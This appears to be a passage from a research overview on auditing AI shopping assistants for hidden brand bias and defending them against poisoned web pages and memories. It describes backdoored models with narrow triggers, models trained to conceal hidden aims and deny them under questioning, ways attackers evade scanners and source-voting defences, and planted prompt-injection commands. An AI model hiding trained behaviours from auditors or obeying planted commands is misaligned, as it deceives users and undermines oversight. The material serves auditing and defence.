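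A preference learned in training can also affect an assistant's answers through its web searches. Monaco and colleagues recorded GPT-5.5's first search query, which it writes before seeing any results. Of the brands later named in its answers to travel questions, that query included 45% of those in the most popular fifth but only 7% of those in the least popular fifth. If such a preference were too weak to affect the answer without search results, it would seem to disappear when search was turned off, even though it came from training.

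The auditor also has to check that turning a feature on or off has the intended effect. With web search available, Gemini used it in only 44% of the researchers' calls, so many of its "search on" answers involved no search. Deleting only the suspicious memory is a cleaner test than changing accounts, because the assistant keeps relevant facts about the user, such as their asthma. But copies of the deleted memory may remain in summaries or past conversations.

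If the bias remains after both switches, an auditor can try to tell whether it comes from the system prompt or from training by running the same model through an API with a neutral prompt. If the bias disappears, the company's system prompt is the likely cause. But the consumer product may differ from the API in other ways, and some companies do not reveal which model their product uses.

Tracing the bias to web pages does not prove poisoning either, since honest reviews may favour the product. The responsible page may also be missing from the assistant's citations. In tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's API retrieved an average of 37 pages per question but cited only about three.

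### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Researchers have used auditing games to test for preferences that come from training. One team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams succeeded.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models that an AI investigator can audit repeatedly. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

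The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts by chatting and setting system prompts. The most effective additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of replying in a chat. A ChatGPT user doesn't have enough control over the input to do this. The success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools for the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

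Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only varied the prompts. The investigator sometimes had good evidence but still did not guess the behaviour correctly. None of the 14 behaviours was a preference for a commercial brand, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often an audit would find such a preference.

### How a narrow trigger escapes a broad audit

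Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it always recommend the purifier to people who mention asthma, and that 1 in 200 purifier questions mentions asthma. If the model names the purifier in 5% of its other answers, its overall mention rate is 5.475%. Distinguishing this from 5% would take nearly 35,000 runs in each condition. About half of audits with 140 randomly chosen purifier questions would include none that mentions asthma.

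In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied this problem with a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour and at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger.

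Five auditing techniques all failed when the auditors did not know which politician the models favoured, even if they knew the trigger. When the auditors knew the politician but not the trigger, each technique succeeded in 0 to 17% of attempts. A brand audit is easier in that an auditor can test a list of 50 brands, but the auditor's questions may still not include the trigger.

The researchers also repeated one audit of the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the politician it favoured with four others. Given both the name and the trigger, the techniques produced the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the favoured politician and 4 to 8% for the others. Like swapping brand names, this comparison helps show that a model favours one particular name rather than any similar name.

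Searching for unusual users as well as unusual answers helps. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which ordinary questioning rarely revealed. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model often invented users from Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions. A similar test of the purifier backdoor might produce an unexpected number of users with asthma.

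### Why the model's own reasons are weak evidence

If an auditor asks the assistant why it chose the purifier, the model generates its explanation in the same way it generated the recommendation, so the explanation is not a record of what caused the choice.

A model's denials are especially weak evidence when the attacker has controlled its training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess, and the models usually hid their behaviour when questioned. Confessions can also be wrong. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to problems they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

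A better test is to change the feature the assistant gives as its reason. If the assistant says it chose the purifier because it is quiet, the auditor can raise the noise level in the description and ask again. If the assistant still ranks the purifier first, however high the listed noise level, quietness was probably not the reason.

### Scanning the model itself

An auditor who has the model's files can look for a backdoor without guessing the right question. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, works in three stages:

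1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change what the model writes.

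The scanner can find a backdoor without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour, and part of the trigger is often enough to reveal the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

A recommendation backdoor would probably be harder to find. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The fast-food backdoor that Li and colleagues planted produces many different answers that mention McDonald's, and its trigger is an ordinary phrase.

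In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) propose a method better suited to triggers based on meaning. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which the models' activity differs most.

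One test backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts, and the better of its two scoring rules gave a ranking quality of 0.78, where 1 is ideal and a random order gives 0.18. The researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. An auditor whose collection had no prompts about asthma could miss the purifier backdoor.

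Attackers can design backdoors to evade some scanners. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger from the model's parameters without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, but on none of 16 when the attacker kept the backdoor's changes out of the part of the model that the method scans and filled that part with other changes.

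| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI investigator using chat | Chat and the system prompt | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| The same investigator with its best tool | Plain-text input outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Five techniques against a narrow loyalty | Chat, plain-text input and control over how answers begin | 0%, or 0–17% if the auditor knew the politician |
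| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Reading the trigger from the parameters | Model files | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, 0 of 16 from an attacker who adapted |
| Comparing internal activity | Model files and a clean model | Ranks suspicious topics but gives no overall detection rate |

Outsiders cannot scan ChatGPT or Gemini because the model files are private. Scanners are more useful to a retailer that wants to check a downloaded model before building a shopping assistant on it. Even if the retailer already suspects that the model favours a particular brand, finding the trigger is hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

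## Which changes to the assistant reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Screening and blocking are meant to keep planted text away from the model. Because some of it may still get through, a developer can also change how the assistant uses what it reads and stores. The easiest change is to add an instruction to the prompt. Wen and colleagues tested five such instructions on the attacked cases in SafeGEO, their shopping test set.

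### Five extra instructions

The request, the candidates and the documents stayed the same. Only the instruction changed:

- *Ignore commands* tells the model to disregard lines aimed at AI systems but to keep using factual claims from the same page.
- *Give reasons* tells it to explain each top recommendation briefly and cite the lines that support it.
- *Balance sources* tells it to compare claims across all the documents and to be cautious about a strong claim that appears only in promotional material.
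- *Require support* tells it to accept an important claim only if the documents clearly support it, and to let any uncertainty affect the ranking.
- *Check evidence first* makes it list the important claims about every candidate before it ranks any of them. It has to label each claim as supported, contradicted, unverified or in need of checking, and cite the lines behind the label.

The table gives the target's top-three rate, averaged over the eight realistic attacks.

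| Extra instruction | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% | 72.6% |
| Ignore commands | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| Give reasons | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 72.5% |
| Balance sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 62.9% |
| Require support | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% | 68.2% |
| Check evidence first | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| No attack (truthful page) | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |

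Having the assistant check the evidence first reduced harm the most with every model, but harm remained far more common than without an attack. Gemma's first choice still broke a firm requirement in 46.6% of attacked cases, down from 75.6%. Results were better than average for air purifiers, where the rate at which the target reached the top three fell from 62.8% to 28.8% with Gemma and from 64.9% to 17.1% with Qwen.

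The check helped more against pages that made false claims than against pages that left something out. With Gemma, it lowered the rate by 46.7 percentage points for a page that used all seven techniques, including a false claim and a command, but by only 20.6 points for a comparison note that omitted the product's drawback. With the check, Gemma still cited only 40.2% of the evidence that contradicted the sellers, up from 12.6%.

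With the five instructions, the share of answers with a best-rated product in the top three rose from 60.8% to 69.7% for Qwen, but fell from 57.7% to 51.4% for DeepSeek and from 47.9% to 43.4% for Devstral. Wen and colleagues used the instructions only on attacked cases, so the effect on ordinary recommendations is unclear.

### Why two of the instructions did so little

The standard request already told the models to ignore instructions inside documents, so repeating this added little. Only two of the eight realistic attacks contained a command, and both also made the product more prominent, which could still influence a model that ignored the command.

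The standard request already asked for short reasons and citations. The extra instruction stressed them and told the model not to add a separate evidence check. This directs the model to support the products it chose rather than look for problems with them, and a seller's page has plenty of supportive lines to quote. With this instruction, the share of contradicting evidence that the model cited fell from 12.6% to 2.2% for Gemma and from 32.5% to 7.5% for Qwen.

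The order of the answer's parts probably matters too. A language model writes from start to finish, and the required format puts the full ranking before the reasons, so the reasons can't change the ranking. The evidence check can affect the ranking because it comes earlier.

Asking for reasons made Gemma rank the target in the top three less often, but the share of its answers with a best-rated product in the top three also fell, from 67.9% to 50.0%. With Devstral, asking for reasons raised the share of contradicting evidence it cited from 4.5% to 31.9%, yet it still promoted the target slightly more often than before.

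### Reading each source on its own

All five instructions leave every page in the same input, where one page can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question once from each source without seeing the rest, so a planted page can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. A program then combines the answers.

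The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose the assistant reads ten sources about purifiers. Six name the same leading product, the other four each name a different one, and none names the seller's. Each source that the seller corrupts can take one vote from the leader and give one to the target. After *c* corrupted sources,

leader's votes = 6 − c, and target's votes = c.

The two tie at *c* = 3, so the seller needs at least three corrupted sources. In general, a target that starts with *b* votes against the leader's *a* needs at least (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2. This limit holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the seller knows exactly how the vote works. The seller needs five if the new pages push the lowest-ranked sources out of the ten and those sources had named other purifiers.

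The vote protects only first place, though. In this example, one corrupted source would move the target into a tie for second place, and two would give it second place outright. A seller profits from any place on the shortlist, so the guarantee is less useful for shopping than for questions with a single answer.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because two sources can give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per source and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords. At the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword has to come from at least two of ten usable sources, so two planted pages could get the target's name past this filter.

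Xiang and colleagues tested the system with one corrupted source in ten. On multiple-choice questions about the news, they proved that 71% of the answers from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, would be correct whatever the corrupted source contained. For short free-text answers, they could prove this for 26 to 38% of questions, depending on the model, the method and the question set. The system did better against two actual attacks, one of them a prompt injection, reducing their success rates from between 37% and 100% to at most 15%. Accuracy on short questions without an attack hardly changed in most tests, but quality scores for longer biographies dropped. With the keyword method, Mistral's score fell from 78.4 to 64.8.

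### Keeping the sources that agree

Keywords lose much of what a page contains. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole sources instead:

1. The model answers the question from each source separately.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. A program finds the largest set of sources that do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked sources.
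4. The assistant writes its answer from the full text of that set.

The researchers proved that the chance of a planted source entering the set shrinks exponentially as the number of sources grows, provided the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the sources and the second model makes few enough mistakes.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini read ten sources, and the top-ranked one contained a planted command. The defence raised the share of questions the model answered correctly from 31.2% to 59.6%. With no attack, accuracy was almost the same with the defence (66.0%) as without it (66.6%).

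Shen and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade the contradiction check. If the right answer was A, the planted source made the model answer "A or B", which the second model rarely treats as contradicting A. When the planted source ranked first, it entered the chosen set in 72.4% of cases, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the assistant usually settled on A. However, an answer of "A or B" would be enough for a seller promoting B, who only needs the product to be mentioned.

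The method is also harder to apply to shopping questions, because two honest guides can recommend different purifiers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume most sources are consistent with each other, and that when this isn't so, their program favours the view in the highest-ranked sources. An assistant could avoid this problem by checking each source for a fact, such as a purifier's filter grade, instead of a recommendation. Honest sources should agree on facts, and the assistant could then rank the products by the facts that the method keeps.

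*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares retrieved texts without questioning the model about each source. The program turns every small combination of texts into a list of numbers and picks one that is close to more than half of the combinations. This requires most combinations to be free of planted text. If the program takes ten texts in pairs, two planted texts leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, which is fewer than half.

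When a fifth of the retrieved texts were planted, the attack succeeded in 1% of cases on one question set, and accuracy was 71%. The accompanying proof shows a limit on how far planted texts can shift the numbers, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Tan and colleagues designed the method to defend against false content rather than prompt injection.

### One author behind many pages

These methods treat agreement between sources as a sign of reliability, which makes sense only if different people wrote the sources. A seller who publishes several pages can supply most of the sources the model reads. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three passages per question that supported the same false answer in different words. The model read five passages per question, and all three planted passages were among them in 52.9% of cases.

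When at least one planted passage reached the model, the attack succeeded in 57.6% of cases without a defence and 51.2% with either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. The defences also lowered accuracy on unattacked questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. With the defences in place, the attack succeeded in 22.8% of cases when one planted passage reached the model, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. These results are consistent with the proofs, which assume that the attacker controls a small share of the sources the model reads, but they show that an attacker can easily exceed that share while planting very little text overall.

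Removing duplicates is an obvious remedy, but its simplest form fails when the copies are reworded. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave a model six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. A filter that counts shared words caught every group of near-identical copies but no group of reworded ones.

Rewording also made the attack stronger. The model gave the attacker's answer in 4.0% of cases when the passages were copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. With copies, it more often declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

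A filter that compares meaning did much better than one that counts words. At one setting, the meaning-based filter caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 98.6% but flagged 12.1% of the harmless pairs.

Li and colleagues' defence, CoordGuard, removes the group of retrieved passages that most resemble each other and the question. It cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But genuine passages about the same thing also resemble each other, and accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A version that removes a group only when the resemblance is unusually strong kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack still succeeded 33.1% of the time.

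Tang and colleagues traced a Chinese network with thousands of accounts. If a shopping assistant took a vote among its sources and counted each account separately, a network that large would have more influence on the result. The assistant's operator could allow one vote per owner instead of one per page. That is feasible for company websites, but a Reddit account doesn't reveal who runs it.

### Separating instructions from retrieved text

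Some designs try to stop hidden commands from working at all. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed such commands least when the input kept the page's structure. Microsoft says the safeguards in its Copilot assistant include filters for known injection patterns and "content separation", which distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content, but it gives no success rates for either.

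Separation doesn't protect against misleading evidence, and a simple version also misses the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their instruction arrives as the user's own message. The assistant would have to label a prefilled prompt as text from a link and refuse to let it change saved memories. A teacher's link to a vocabulary exercise would still work, because it doesn't need to save anything to memory.

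A stricter rule would bar the assistant from saving memories while it handles any outside text. The assistant could still obey a hidden command in a document during that conversation, but the command would not affect later ones. The user would lose some convenience, because the assistant could not, for example, remember the asthma mentioned in a doctor's letter.

A milder option is to have a separate program choose memories. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, this kept out most of the false memories with Claude but few with DeepSeek.

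### Consent and a record of where memories came from

Microsoft's other safeguard lets users see and delete memories, but only after the assistant has stored them. If the assistant asked before storing a memory, the user could reject a planted one before it affected any advice. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5, a false memory influenced about half of later conversations on a related subject. If users rejected nine in ten false memories when asked, that share would fall to about 5%.

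The nine-in-ten figure may be optimistic, because a planted preference for a brand looks harmless and people who see many approval requests may accept them without reading. The requests would be more useful if they showed the exact text and where it came from, such as "from a link on a seller's website". Asking for consent is also harder in systems like OpenAI's newer one, which builds memories in the background from many conversations. There is no single moment to ask, unless the assistant asks about each change to its summary.

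A record of origin would also help after a memory is stored. If each memory carried its source and date, the assistant could ignore memories from sellers' pages when it recommends products. The record should also link each memory to any notes derived from it, so that when the assistant deletes a memory, it can also delete copies like those in the MemoryDojo experiments. The method fails when users paste in someone else's prompt, because the record would list the user as the source.

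A-MemGuard, a defence for agents that learn from stored experience, compares memories with each other. The agent works out what several related memories would lead it to do, and treats a memory as suspect if it would lead to a different action from the rest. It also keeps lessons from past mistakes in a separate store and consults them before acting. This requires extra reasoning at each step. The method resembles voting across sources and has similar weaknesses. If a user has only one saved line about purifiers, the agent has nothing to compare it with, and several copies of a planted instruction could appear to confirm each other.

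### What each defence costs

| Defence | Way in | Cost | Attackers who know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking evidence before ranking | Web pages and product data | A longer answer, with checks on about 20 candidates; fewer best-rated products with two of four models | Not tested; the attack pages were the same as without the defence |
| RobustRAG | Web pages, including commands | 1.16 to 3.65 times the usual response time; worse long answers | The proofs cover them if they corrupt few enough sources |
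| ReliabilityRAG | Web pages, including commands | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds more with ten sources, 0.8 to 1.1 with 50; minority views may disappear | A proof with similar limits, and one attack designed to evade the check |
| PRA-RAG | Web pages, but not commands | Extra retrieved texts and comparisons between them | The proof covers any planted text while most combinations stay clean |
| CoordGuard | Several pages by one author | About 0.03 seconds; 1 to 14 points of accuracy without an attack | Tested with varied wording and weaker coordination, but not with attacks tuned to the whole system |
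| Consent and a record of origin | Saved memories | Interruptions, and the loss of some useful memories | No test results from Microsoft for its related memory controls |

The response times come from small models running on a single graphics processor, so they would be different for a large commercial assistant. In both studies, most of the added time comes from reading each source separately, and a company can do those readings in parallel.

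None of these defences protects users from the operator, because a company that uses its system prompt to promote a sponsor can also leave out the evidence check. The defences also offer limited help against a preference learned in training, because the model that checks the evidence has the same preference. A second model from a different developer could do the checking, but this would require an extra model call, and models often favour the same brands and sources. Cleaner training data addresses these biases more directly.
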